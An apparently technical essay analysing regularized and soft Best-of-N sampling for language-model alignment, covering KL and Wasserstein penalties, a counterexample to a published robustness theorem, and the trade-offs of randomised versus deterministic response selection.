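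Cosine distance breaks the rule, because the distance from y0 to y90 is 1 directly but 0.586 in total through y45. The step in the proof fails for i = y0, j = y45 and k = y90, where |C(i, k) − C(j, k)| is 0.707 but C(i, j) is only 0.293. This happens because cosine distance equals half the squared straight-line distance between unit-length embeddings, and squaring makes several short steps add up to less than one long one. *Optimal Transport on Discrete Domains* (2018) notes that the one-function identity does not extend to the other Wasserstein distances, and one of those uses the squared distance.

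The proof in Appendix A of Ichihara and colleagues' paper starts from the correct two-function formula, eliminates g, then shows that if f satisfies the condition on pairs, the best g is −f. This also holds for cosine distance, because this step requires only that C(i, i) = 0. But the appendix never shows that the best f satisfies the condition, so it proves only that the one-function maximum is at most W, the bound derived above, and not that the two are equal.

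The textbook also proves a result that gives the actual worst case over L_β. In a network whose links have given lengths, limiting how much a single function changes along each link produces the Wasserstein distance based on shortest-path lengths. The responses form such a network if a link of length C(i, j) joins every pair. The worst loss over L_β is then β times this Wasserstein distance, in which y0 and y90 are 0.586 apart instead of 1. The shortest path between two responses is never longer than the direct link, so the penalised objective can be below the guaranteed value but never above it.

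The following table compares the two quantities for the optimal policy in the example and for always returning y90. The last two columns repeat the comparison after raising the proxy reward of y90 from 0.5 to 0.7.

| Policy | Penalised objective, R(y90) = 0.5 | Worst case over L_β, R(y90) = 0.5 | Penalised objective, R(y90) = 0.7 | Worst case over L_β, R(y90) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y0 with probability 1/3, y90 with 2/3 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.369 | 0.369 |
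| Always y90 | 0.069 | 0.207 | 0.269 | 0.407 |

With the original rewards, the penalised objective understates the guarantee for always returning y90, but the mixture still scores higher on both criteria. With the higher reward, SRBoN-WD still chooses the mixture, while the maximin policy over L_β is to return y90 every time. According to Theorem 3.2, the same policies maximise both objectives, so this is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The 0.369 that SRBoN-WD computes for its own policy is still a correct guarantee, but the claim that no other policy has a better one is false.

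The premise is also stricter than it looks, because responses that lie between two others further limit how much the errors of those two can differ. For two responses at right angles, the limit is β if we consider only that pair. If there were other responses every 10 degrees between them, the limits on the nine small steps would add up to only 0.137β, and with one every degree the total would be 0.014β. These intermediate responses count even if the reference model almost never produces them. In a large enough space of texts, L_β could contain little besides errors that are almost the same for every response.

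### Repairing the theorem

The simplest repair is to replace the cost function with one that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the angle between embeddings or the straight-line distance between embeddings scaled to unit length. The one-function proof works with either, but the optimal policy may change because distances no longer grow in the same proportions.

It is also possible to keep cosine distance and change the set of errors. Let T_β contain every perturbation for which

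Σ_j π_ref(j) max_i { ΔR(i) − βC(i, j) } ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is the highest penalised objective any policy could reach if the error were the reward. T_β is therefore the set of errors that lower no policy's expected reward by more than its penalty. The KL set has the same interpretation. Its constraint is equivalent to β log Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(ΔR(y)/β) ≤ 0, whose left-hand side is the highest KL-penalised objective with ΔR in place of R.

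To see that the worst loss over T_β equals the penalty, multiply the two-function formula by β and write ΔR for βf. For a given ΔR, choosing the best g leaves

βW(π, π_ref) = max over ΔR of { E_π[ΔR] − Σ_j π_ref(j) max_i { ΔR(i) − βC(i, j) } }.

Adding a constant to ΔR changes both terms by the same amount, so we can shift any maximiser to make the second term zero. The shifted ΔR lies in T_β and causes a loss of exactly βW(π, π_ref). SRBoN-WD is therefore the maximin policy over T_β, for cosine distance and any other cost function.

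T_β contains all of L_β and some errors that change more abruptly. One of these, in the three-response example, is ΔR = (−0.569, −0.276, 0.431). Its values for y90 and y45 differ by 0.707, although L_β allows a difference of only 0.293. Against this error, always returning y90 loses 0.431, which equals the penalty for that choice. A developer who believes the proxy could make such errors has a reason to prefer SRBoN-WD's more cautious choice. One who trusts L_β's condition on pairs could use the shortest-path cost instead and get a better guarantee.

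*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using two functions from the start. They train a language model with a Wasserstein penalty on each token (a word or piece of a word), adding an entropy term that makes the distance faster to compute. One of the two functions is then deducted from the reward, much as ΔR is here. They mention the one-function version only for Euclidean cost. In a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, their method beat training with a KL penalty in 60.8% of comparisons using Euclidean distance between token embeddings and in 64.4% using cosine distance. That difference is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations, so using cosine distance, which breaks the triangle inequality, did not visibly harm performance.

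### Which errors each penalty covers

In the KL set, the proxy can overrate a single response y by at most β log(1/π_ref(y)), which depends on how probable y is. In T_β, the limit is β Σ_j π_ref(j) C(y, j), which is β times the average cosine distance from y to a reference response, so it depends on how similar y is to the reference responses.

For long texts, these limits are on very different scales. The KL divergence for a policy that always returns y is log(1/π_ref(y)). Jinnai and colleagues drew 128 responses to one prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and report KL divergences between 627 and 5,870. On those figures, the proxy can overrate any one of the 128 by 600β and stay within the KL set, provided it is almost exactly right about everything else. T_β never allows more than 2β, so values of β are not comparable between the two penalties.

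The KL set is much stricter about widespread errors. If the proxy gives the same excess to a whole class of responses that makes up half of the reference model's output, the excess can be at most β ln 2 ≈ 0.69β, however many responses the class contains. Splitting one response into ten equally likely wordings raises the KL limit for each of them by 2.3β. If all ten have the same embedding, the Wasserstein limit does not change, and L_β requires the proxy to make the same error on every one. This requirement is plausible if errors come from misjudging what a response means, but less plausible if the proxy reacts to formatting or to a particular phrase.

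Probability and similarity also pick out different responses as typical. Jinnai and colleagues measured each response's distance from the centre of the samples, using the ten main directions of variation in the embeddings. This distance had a correlation of −0.85 with the response's average similarity to the other samples, but was only weakly correlated with its log probability. Length probably explains part of the difference. Ichihara and colleagues found correlations of −0.85 to −0.92 between a response's length and its probability under the reference model, so the KL set tends to allow larger errors on longer responses simply because of their length.

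The contrast may be smaller during training. Na and colleagues compared the two penalties over a training run and found a correlation of 0.917, with the Wasserstein penalty usually milder. However, they compared distributions over the next token, whereas the probability of a whole response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

Ichihara and colleagues suggest that SRBoN-WD has an advantage over SRBoN-KL because its constraint on the errors does not depend on π_ref. This is true of the condition on pairs in L_β, where the reference model only sets the average. But in T_β, the set that exactly matches the cosine penalty, the reference probabilities also help determine how abruptly the error can change from one response to the next.

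## What is lost when the rule returns one response

Both robustness theorems apply to policies that choose a response at random. The practical rules use the same penalised objectives but return the single candidate with the highest penalised score. The lower bound on the true reward still holds, because it applies to any policy. But the best available guarantee gets worse by an amount we can calculate.

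### The two practical rules

RBoN began as a heuristic in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the KL-penalised objective that developers use to train a language model on human preferences. It replaces the policy in that objective with a point mass, meaning a policy that always returns one particular response, and picks whichever of the N candidates gives the best value of the objective. Developers had usually limited over-optimisation in BoN by drawing fewer candidates, which also gives up some of the improvement, whereas a penalty allows the system to keep all N.

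The KL divergence of a point mass on y has a single term, log(1/π_ref(y)). RBoN-KL therefore returns the candidate that maximises

R(y) + β log π_ref(y).

The Wasserstein distance also becomes simple, because there is only one possible transport plan: all the probability moves to y. The distance is the average cost of getting from a reference response to y, which Jinnai and colleagues estimate from the candidates themselves. RBoN-WD returns the candidate that maximises

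R(y) − β · (1/N) Σ_y′ C(y, y′),

where C is the cosine distance and the sum runs over all N candidates, including y itself at distance zero. They added this second rule because the performance of RBoN-KL depended heavily on the choice of β. When they revised the paper in 2025, they renamed RBoN-WD as MBR-BoN and made it the main method. RBoN-KL moved to an appendix, which introduces it as the naive way of adding a penalty.

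Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is an older method from speech recognition and machine translation that uses no reward model. It treats each candidate as a possible right answer and returns the one with the highest average similarity to all of them. If similarity is 1 − C, this is the candidate with the smallest RBoN-WD penalty, so RBoN-WD is a weighted combination of BoN and MBR decoding.

For cosine distance, if every embedding is scaled to unit length, the average distance from y to the N candidates is 1 minus the dot product of y's embedding with the mean of the N vectors. The method therefore chooses the response whose embedding is closest in direction to that mean, which makes it the most central candidate. Finding it adds little time. In a timing test with 128 candidates, Jinnai and colleagues needed 134 seconds to generate the responses and about 2 seconds to compute the similarities.

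### The guarantee for a single response

Applied to a point mass, the KL guarantee becomes

R*(y) ≥ R(y) + β log π_ref(y)

for any error in S_β, which restates the earlier limit on how far the proxy can overrate a single response.

The right-hand side of the guarantee is the RBoN-KL score. Since the penalised objective equals the guaranteed value for each policy separately, RBoN-KL picks the single response on the list with the highest guaranteed value. Ichihara and colleagues remark that the guarantees do not directly apply to RBoN. They are right about optimality among all policies but too pessimistic about the inequality, which applies as it stands.

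The Wasserstein guarantee also covers a point mass, meaning a policy that always returns one response y. If the error lies in L_β, the true reward of y is at least R(y) minus β times the average distance from y to the reference responses. The RBoN-WD score is the same quantity, except that it averages over a sample instead of the whole reference distribution.

This bound holds for cosine distance, but because cosine distance violates the triangle inequality, RBoN-WD can miss the safest response over L_β. Over the larger set T_β, the bound is exact and RBoN-WD picks the best single response. Over L_β, the bound can be too low, by different amounts for different responses. In the earlier example of y0, y45 and y90 with β = 1, suppose the proxy reward of y90 is 0.4 instead of 0.5. The RBoN-WD scores of y45 and y90 are then 0.005 and −0.031, so the rule returns y45. But the true reward of y45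 can fall to 0.005 for an error in L_β, while that of y90 can't fall below 0.107 for any error in that set.

A guarantee for a single response has one advantage over a guarantee for a mixture: it limits the true reward of the response that the user actually receives, and not only an average over possible draws. For long texts, though, the KL version promises very little. At the divergences that Jinnai and colleagues reported for their 128 Mistral responses, the penalty would take between 6 and 59 points off the guaranteed reward even at β = 0.01. (This treats the returned text as fixed in advance. Drawing a fresh pool of candidates each time also spreads probability over many texts, which the calculation ignores.)

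### What a mixture adds under the KL penalty

In the KL example, the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their proxy rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1.8. The guaranteed values of four ways of choosing are:

| Rule | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoN (always C) | 1.639 | 0.191 | −14.294 |
| RBoN-KL | 1.639 (C) | 0.307 (A) | −5.931 (A) |
| Sampling from π_ref | 1.310 | 1.310 | 1.310 |
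| SRBoN-KL | 1.646 | 1.364 | 1.315 |

At β = 1, RBoN-KL improves on BoN, but both are far below plain sampling from the reference model, which ignores the proxy. RBoN-KL has a better guarantee than plain sampling only if β is below about 0.30. Plain sampling does so well partly because of the premise, since S_β excludes any error that overrates the reference model's responses on average.

To see what randomising contributes, we can split the KL divergence into its two parts. For any policy,

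E_π[R] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[R + β log π_ref] + β H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy. The first term on the right is the average RBoN-KL score of the responses that the policy returns. For the optimal mixture at β = 1 this average is 0.267, which is less than the 0.307 of RBoN-KL's choice. The entropy adds 1.097 and brings the total to 1.364.

The entropy term appears only because the theorem assumes that the error is fixed before the response is drawn. If the error could depend on the drawn response, each response could receive its own worst-case error, and the guaranteed value would be the average score alone. No mixture can have a higher average score than the best single response, so RBoN-KL would then be the maximin policy. RBoN-KL is also the right choice for someone who needs a floor under every returned response, whereas the optimal mixture returns C 31% of the time,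 and the floor for C is only 0.191.

Timing also explains why the theorem needs mixtures. A chooser who learns the error before picking can secure a true reward of 1.364 with a single response, because the optimal mixture averages at least that much under any error in S_β, so at least one response must reach it. A chooser who has to commit to a single response first can secure only 0.307. When mixtures are allowed, the chooser can secure 1.364 in either order. The optimal mixture and its worst error form a saddle point, where neither the chooser nor the adversary can do better by changing alone.

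A saddle point like this normally requires the chooser's options to form a convex set, in which every point between two options is also an option. The triangle of policies is convex, but the set of its three corners is not, because the point halfway between A and B is a coin flip between them, which is not a corner.

The indifference property is also lost. To hurt a policy that always returns A, the adversary overrates A as much as possible and underrates everything else. One such error overrates A by 0.668 and underrates B and C by 3 each, which makes the true rewards 0.332, 4.5 and 4.8. Someone who knew this would switch to C. Even a little randomising helps, since returning A 99% of the time and B and C 0.5% each raises the guaranteed value from 0.307 to 0.369. Brekelmans and colleagues likewise find, in a single-choice example, that indifference holds for the optimal policy and fails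 for a suboptimal one.

### How large the loss can be

The guaranteed value of any policy is below the optimum by β times its divergence from π*, the optimal mixture. For a point mass on y, the shortfall is β log(1/π*(y)). The RBoN-KL score of a response equals β log π*(y) plus a constant, so RBoN-KL returns the response that π* returns most often. With n responses, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/n and at most 1. Therefore

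0 ≤ shortfall of RBoN-KL ≤ β log n.

In the example, the shortfall is 1.058 and the upper limit is ln 3 ≈ 1.099. They are close because π* is nearly uniform. The limit does not apply to BoN, whose shortfall is 1.174.

The same bound applies to a fixed pool of N candidates if we compare RBoN-KL with the best mixture over that pool. For N = 128, the loss is at most 4.85β. If one candidate leads all the others by 10β, the loss is below 0.006β. Large leads are probably common with long texts, because log probabilities within one pool can differ by thousands. The optimal mixture weights each candidate by π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β), so unless differences in reward cancel out these gaps, nearly all the weight goes to one candidate, and SRBoN-KL on that pool would behave almost exactly like RBoN-KL.

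Under the Wasserstein penalty, the best mixture and the best single response have guaranteed values over T_β of

Σ_j π_ref(j) max_i { R(i) − βC(i, j) } and max_i Σ_j π_ref(j) { R(i) − βC(i, j) }.

The formulas differ only in the order of the average and the maximum. A mixture can send each reference response j to a different destination, while a single response must be the destination for all of them. With the original rewards and β = 1, the RBoN-WD scores of y0, y45 and y90 are −0.431, 0.005 and 0.069. The rule therefore returns y90, as BoN would, and guarantees a value of 0.069, compared with 0.236 for the optimal mixture. The whole difference comes from the third of draws that are y0. The mixture leaves them at y0, but RBoN-WD has to move them to y90, which adds a penalty of 1 and raises the reward by only 0.5.

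No mixture can have a guaranteed value above the highest proxy reward. Always returning BoN's choice has a guaranteed value equal to the highest proxy reward minus a penalty, which is β times that response's average distance from the reference responses. RBoN-WD does at least as well, so it falls short of the best mixture by at most this penalty. With cosine distance the penalty never exceeds 2β, however many responses there are, so returning a single response tends to lose less guaranteed value than it does under the KL penalty.

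Similar gaps are familiar in operations research. Kawase and Sumita (2018), in *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization*, give a minimal case in which the chooser can take one of two items and there are two possible objectives, each rewarding a different item. The best deterministic choice guarantees 0, and a coin flip guarantees 1/2. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) describes the general relationship for a related criterion. Choosing a single option is an integer program, and allowing randomisation gives its linear relaxation, in which fractions are allowed. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) reviews later work on when randomising helps, including Delage and Saif's bounds on how much.

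In many of those problems, randomising also makes the calculation easier. In Kawase and Sumita's setting, the options are sets of items, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of items. Even approximating the best deterministic choice is intractable (NP-hard), while an algorithm can often find a good mixture efficiently. Response selection doesn't have this difficulty because a program can score all N candidates, so the only argument for randomising is the guarantee it provides.

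### Very small and very large penalties

The four rules agree when β is close to zero and separate as it grows:

| Rule | As β falls to 0 | As β grows |
|---|---|---|
| RBoN-KL | BoN | The most probable response |
| RBoN-WD | BoN | The most central response |
| SRBoN-KL | BoN | Sampling from π_ref |
| SRBoN-WD | BoN | Sampling from π_ref |

Jinnai and colleagues describe a larger β as bringing the output closer to the reference model. This is true for the stochastic rules, but for RBoN-KL it is true only in the sense that the rule favours responses with a higher reference probability. In the KL example, RBoN-KL returns C for β below 0.74, B between 0.74 and 0.98, and A for anything higher. The reference model returns A only half the time, so the divergence from it remains at 0.693 however large β becomes. A language model's most probable text can also be unusual in other ways. Ichihara and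 colleagues found a strong negative correlation between length and probability, so a heavy KL penalty should push RBoN-KL towards short answers, while samples from the reference model would keep their normal lengths.

RBoN-WD has a different limit. In the Wasserstein example, it switches from y90 to y45 when β passes 1.27, because y45 has an average distance of 0.195 from the three responses, while the other two each have 0.431. By then SRBoN-WD has already become plain sampling, which returns each response a third of the time. Both are ways of being cautious, but RBoN-WD returns only the middle response instead of spreading its choices over the whole range.

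Minimum Bayes risk decoding has some theoretical support, which makes this limit more attractive than the most probable response. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures the quality of a response by its expected utility under the distribution of human-written text. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the method approaches the best achievable utility at a rate of n^(−1/2), where n is the number of samples used to compute the average similarity. In several cases, the method converges faster than choosing the most probable response does. The result concerns similarity to human-written text, so it does not depend on a reward model or assumptions about its errors.

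Raising β is meant to express more distrust of the proxy, but it also lowers the guarantee for a single response without limit, as the table for the KL example shows. A point mass is always some distance from a reference distribution that can return more than one response, and β multiplies that distance. Sampling from π_ref has no penalty at any β. In the KL example, the deterministic rules are therefore closest to optimal when the proxy needs the least correction.

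### Whether randomising is worth it

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their theorems and the earlier rules. They write that "the results are not exactly the same" because Jinnai and colleagues required a deterministic choice, but they think their analysis helps to explain why RBoN performed well. They call RBoN a practical implementation of the robust method and leave the analysis of the deterministic rules to future work. In their limitations, they note that the deterministic versions are "often preferred for their predictability and safety" in real applications.

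The paper does not elaborate on that preference. RBoN is only partly predictable, since a new pool of candidates can produce a different answer to the same prompt. The safety argument is stronger if safety means that each returned response meets a minimum standard, and RBoN-KL is the best choice for that.

A more general argument against randomising is that the true reward is a fixed function, even if nobody knows it, and under any fixed reward some single response is at least as good as every mixture. The same is true if the developer is uncertain about the true reward but can assign probabilities to what it might be. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, presents this as the standard Bayesian argument that randomising is never strictly better than the best single act, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities of a mixture. He quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who found it hard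 to believe that serious people would settle important decisions by tossing a coin.

The two-response example from the beginning shows what this argument leaves out. There, A and B are worth 4 and 1 if the proxy overrates B, and 0 and 3 if it overrates A. Let p be the probability that it overrates B. Always returning A earns 4p on average, and always returning B earns 3 − 2p. At p = 0.7, A earns 2.8. At p = 0.3, B earns 2.4. Returning A a third of the time and B otherwise earns 2 on average whatever p is, so the developer can guarantee that average without knowing p. A developer who does know p would earn more by always returning the better response, except at p = 0.5, where both responses also earn 2.

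Icard's argument also assumes that the choice has no effect on the state of the world. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns your strategy before moving. A reward model's error on a given prompt is usually fixed before anyone selects a response, so the adversary in the theorems is normally only a way to calculate the worst case. Other fields do face real adversaries. Kawase and Sumita mention that Los Angeles airport, the US air marshals and the US Coast Guard have all used randomised schedules against attackers who might study their routines. A person who searches for prompts on which a chatbot reliably returns an overrated answer resembles those attackers, and randomised selection would make the trick work only some of the time.

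Philosophers have found it hard to justify randomising when no such opponent exists. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, examines several justifications and concludes that all of them lead to difficulties. Icard accepts two justifications. One applies to agents with limited memory, which has no obvious bearing on choosing among N scored responses. The other is that someone who is unsure what to do should take the best-looking option they know of, even if it involves chance. This fits a developer who can describe a set of possible reward errors but has no credible probabilities for them.

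The essay *The Power of Noise* defends randomising on engineering grounds. It argues that worst-case analysis, which typically leads to randomising, is important for building modular software, because a component that works for every case in a stated range can go into a larger system without anyone having to estimate how often each case will occur. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) points out that randomised decisions also suit someone who will act several times and cares about the total. If thousands of users ask the same question, a mixture would give an overrated answer to only some of them, while a system that always returns that answer would give it to all of them. The benefit is less certain across different questions, because unrelated errors average out anyway, and hedging helps mainly with a bias that affects many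 prompts in the same way.

I favour the deterministic rules when the main requirement is a minimum quality for each answer, and the mixtures when it is high average quality over many answers.

 

In practice, the benefit of randomising may be small. Khattar and colleagues tested a version of BoN that draws a candidate at random, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. They ran it on their 60 robotics tasks, with ten repetitions and N fixed at 75. They tried four strengths of randomisation and compared them with ordinary BoN on how often the robot completed the task safely and how often it violated a constraint. No single setting was best on both measures for every type of error they put into the simulator, and they describe the improvement as modest.

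## What is lost when the candidates are only a sample

The KL theorem compares policies over a complete list of responses and uses the reference probability of each one. A decoding rule has only N random draws to choose from. The resulting problem depends on what the program uses for π_ref when it computes the penalty. Ichihara and colleagues leave this unclear, because their formulas sum over the drawn candidates, but their paper describes π_ref as the language model, which spreads its probability over all possible texts.

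### Giving every candidate the same probability

The simplest substitute for π_ref is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N draws a probability of 1/N. Jinnai and colleagues use it for the Wasserstein penalty. It works well there because the average distance from a response to the candidates is a sample mean of numbers between 0 and 2, so with 128 candidates its standard error is at most about 0.09.

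With a KL penalty, the same substitution makes RBoN-KL return the same response as BoN at any β, provided the candidates are all different. A policy that always returns one candidate then has a divergence of log N, whichever candidate it is, so the penalty lowers every score by the same β log N.

Repeated candidates are an exception. A response that appears k times has a penalty of log(N/k), so the rule picks the response with the highest R(y) + β log k. This compromise between BoN and a majority vote might be useful for multiple-choice answers, but long texts almost never repeat word for word.

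Mixtures don't have this problem. The divergence of a mixture over N different candidates is log N minus the mixture's entropy, so spreading the probability out still lowers the penalty.

### Using the model's own probabilities

RBoN-KL avoids the collapse by using the language model's actual probability for each response. The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty grows with length. Jinnai and colleagues' range of 627 to 5,870 comes from 128 answers to a question about famous actors who started on Broadway. The mean was 1,854 and the standard deviation 1,039.

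These figures look too high. The main experiments limit responses to 256 tokens, so 5,870 would be at least 23 per token. Choosing tokens uniformly at random from Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000 would give only 10.4 per token. Perhaps the limit did not apply to this prompt, or the calculation included something else. But even at 1 per token, a full-length response would have a penalty of 256β.

Penalties this large leave a single response with almost no guarantee unless β is tiny. The average penalty of 1,854β falls to one point only when β is about 0.0005. But lowering β also shrinks the perturbation set, so at that setting the premise fails if the proxy overrates half of the model's output by as little as 0.0004 points. When Ichihara and colleagues tuned β for RBoN-KL, the best value for all 15 combinations of dataset and proxy was 0.0001, the smallest they tried.

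Most of the penalty comes from treating the returned text as fixed in advance, when in fact the decoder draws a new pool each time. A rule that picks one of N draws can return y only if y is among them, and the probability of that is at most N π_ref(y). The log ratio between the rule's probabilities and the reference probabilities therefore never exceeds log N, and neither does the divergence. For any error in S_β,

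E[R*] ≥ E[R] − β log N,

where both expectations refer to the returned response and average over new pools. This covers BoN, RBoN-KL and RBoN-WD. With 128 candidates the penalty is 4.85β instead of an average of 1,854β. The KL guarantee is therefore still useful for average quality, but it provides no useful minimum for the particular text that a user receives.

### Estimating a divergence from samples

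Jinnai and colleagues also argue against the KL penalty on the grounds that KL estimates are unreliable when samples are few. They infer this from a theorem that any high-confidence lower bound on a KL divergence needs a number of samples exponential in the divergence.

The theorem is from McAllester and Stratos (2018), *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. Suppose we know a distribution p completely but have only N samples from another distribution, q. We want a formula that uses p and the samples to compute a lower bound B on D_KL(p ‖ q), and the bound must hold with probability at least 1 − δ for every p and q. Then, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, B is at most ln N, however large the true divergence is.

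The proof mixes a little of p into q:

q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.

Since q̃ is at least p/N everywhere, D_KL(p ‖ q̃) is at most ln N. A valid B can therefore exceed ln N on samples from q̃ with probability at most δ. But there is at least a one-in-four chance that none of the N samples from q̃ came from its p component, and in that case they have the same distribution as samples from q. So B can exceed ln N on samples from q with probability at most 4δ. With 128 samples, the largest divergence that can be certified is about 4.85. Certifying 627 would take about 10^272 samples.

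This is an obstacle when a model's owner provides only the text it generates. It does not affect RBoN-KL, which takes π_ref(y) directly from the model and needs no estimate. The theorem also concerns lower bounds on the divergence, whereas a guarantee that subtracts the divergence needs an upper bound. Jinnai and colleagues' other objection, that KL treats two wordings of the same sentence as unrelated, is more relevant to RBoN-KL.

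### Counting the reference twice

SRBoN-KL has a different problem. As Ichihara and colleagues define it, the rule draws a candidate with probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). That weight is right for a list that contains every response once, but the candidates are drawn from π_ref, so the more probable responses are already over-represented in the pool.

To find the effect, let w(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). The rule returns candidate Y_i with probability w(Y_i) / Σ_j w(Y_j). When N is large, a response y makes up a fraction π_ref(y) of the draws, and each copy has weight w(y). The probability of returning y therefore approaches

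π_ref(y)² exp(R(y)/β) / Σ_y′ π_ref(y′)² exp(R(y′)/β).

One factor of π_ref comes from the sampling and the other from the weight. The resulting policy is the one that would be optimal if the reward were R + β log π_ref, which is the RBoN-KL score. For the three responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and proxy rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1.8, the two policies are:

| β | π* for A, B, C | SRBoN-KL on a large sample | Guaranteed value of π* | Guaranteed value of SRBoN-KL |
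|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001, 0.069, 0.930 | 0.002, 0.101, 0.898 | 1.646 | 1.646 |
| 1 | 0.347, 0.344, 0.309 | 0.513, 0.304, 0.183 | 1.364 | 1.297 |
| 10 | 0.484, 0.306, 0.210 | 0.644, 0.244, 0.112 | 1.315 | 0.732 |

At β = 1, the double count makes SRBoN-KL worse than ignoring the proxy. Sampling from the reference model guarantees 1.310, while even the expected proxy reward of SRBoN-KL is only 1.298. Raising β doesn't help, because the policy then approaches one proportional to π_ref², which returns A 66% of the time.

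Removing duplicates would solve the problem if the pool contained every possible response. That is feasible with three possible responses but not with text, where there are hardly any duplicates to remove. RBoN-KL is not affected in the same way, because the highest score in a pool doesn't depend on how many copies of a response it contains.

For text, the double count favours short answers. Each additional token lowers a response's probability, but a language model still writes many long answers because there are vastly more of them. Weighting the sampled answers by π_ref again penalises each long answer for its low probability, even though the mix of answers in the pool already reflects π_ref. Suppose that a pool contains one short answer and 127 long ones, all with the same proxy reward, and that each long answer is e^10 (about 22,000) times less probable than the short one. Ten more tokens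 with an average log probability of −1 would produce that gap. SRBoN-KL then returns the short answer 99.4% of the time, and any one long answer needs a proxy reward 10β higher to have the same chance as the short one. Ichihara and colleagues suggest this length bias as one reason why SRBoN-KL did poorly in their experiments, though they do not mention the double count.

### Soft Best-of-N

The remedy is to leave π_ref out of the weights. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rule that does this:

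1. Draw N responses Y_1, …, Y_N independently from π_ref.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each.
3. Return Y_i with probability exp(R(Y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(R(Y_j)/β).

The rule does not require π_ref(y), so it works with a model that provides only text. As β falls to zero, the rule becomes BoN. As β grows, its choice approaches a uniform draw from the pool, which is equivalent to a single draw from the reference model.

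Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* by maximising the expected proxy reward plus β times the entropy of the choice among candidates (they write 1/β for the β used here). Up to a constant, this is the KL-penalised objective with the empirical distribution as the reference. Using the empirical distribution as the reference turned RBoN-KL into BoN, but it is therefore harmless when the rule can randomise. Within a given pool of different candidates, Soft Best-of-N is the maximin policy over errors that satisfy (1/N) Σ_i exp(ΔR(Y_i)/β) ≤ 1.

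For the procedure as a whole, the probability of returning y is

π_N(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) · E[1/Z_N(y)],

where Z_N(y) is the average of exp(R/β) over y and N − 1 other draws. The formula for π* is the same except that it has 1/Z in place of the expectation. With N = 1 the exponentials cancel and π_N is the reference model. As N grows, Z_N(y) settles down to Z and π_N approaches π*. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove that

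D_KL(π* ‖ π_N) ≤ log(1 + v/N),

where v is the variance of exp(R/β) under π_ref, divided by Z². The divergence therefore falls at least as fast as 1/N. In the three-response example, v is 0.113 at β = 1 and 3.34 at β = 0.1, so ten candidates bring the divergence below 0.012 and 0.29 respectively. For rewards between 0 and 1, they also show that the expected proxy reward is below that of π* by at most a fraction M/(M + N), where M = exp(1/β)/Z − 1.

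They also claim that the KL divergence cannot in general fall faster than 1/N, but their two-response example contradicts this. In it, two equally likely responses have rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy returns the better response with probability 0.731. Soft Best-of-N does so with probability 0.5, 0.616 and 0.658 for N = 1, 2 and 3, and for large N the remaining gap is about 0.18/N. The KL divergence between two close distributions is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls as 1/N². The 1/N upper bound still holds, but it is loose in this example.

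How much of the robustness guarantee survives? The convergence theorem doesn't answer this directly, because the shortfall in guaranteed value is β D_KL(π_N ‖ π*), with the two policies in the opposite order. A short argument does. Within each pool, the penalised objective that Soft Best-of-N maximises has the value

β log( (1/N) Σ_i exp(R(Y_i)/β) ).

The penalty in the expression above is the divergence of the choice from a uniform pick from the pool. Averaged over pools, this penalty is at least the divergence of the returned text from π_ref, because hiding the pool cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart (the data-processing inequality). The average of the expression over pools is therefore a lower bound on the guaranteed value of Soft Best-of-N over the original set S_β.

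In the three-response example with β = 1, the bound is 1.310 for N = 1, 1.336 for N = 2 and 1.361 for N = 16, compared with 1.364 for π*. A developer can estimate the bound from the scores alone, without response probabilities.

### How many candidates are enough

For rewards between 0 and 1, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues show that D_KL(π* ‖ π_N) is at most ε whenever β ≥ 1/log(1 + 4Nε). With 128 candidates and ε = 0.1, this condition becomes β ≥ 0.253. Meeting it with half that β would take about 6,800 candidates, because the required number grows exponentially in 1/β.

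That rule has to cover the least favourable distribution of rewards. *The sample size required in importance sampling*, by Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), supports a more specific estimate. Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution by weighting draws from another, and Soft Best-of-N's selection probabilities are such weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number of draws needed is roughly exp(D_KL(π* ‖ π_ref)), provided that the log ratio of the two distributions is usually close to its average. With far fewer draws, the pool probably contains none of the responses that π* would usually return. A divergence of 5 requires about 150 candidates, and a divergence of 10 requires about 22,000.

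The divergence of π* from π_ref depends on how rare high scores are. Aminian and colleagues rescale rewards to percentiles, so the scores of the reference model's responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For small β, the divergence is then about log(1/β) − 1, and the required number of candidates is on the order of 0.37/β. At β = 0.01, that is about 37 candidates, compared with more than 10^43 under the general rule.

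At the other extreme, suppose that one draw in a million scores 1 and the rest score 0. At β = 0.05, π* returns the high-scoring response 99.8% of the time and has a guaranteed value of 0.309. A pool of 128 responses almost never contains that response, so Soft Best-of-N behaves like the reference model and its guaranteed value is close to zero.

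## Do real reward errors lie in the assumed set?

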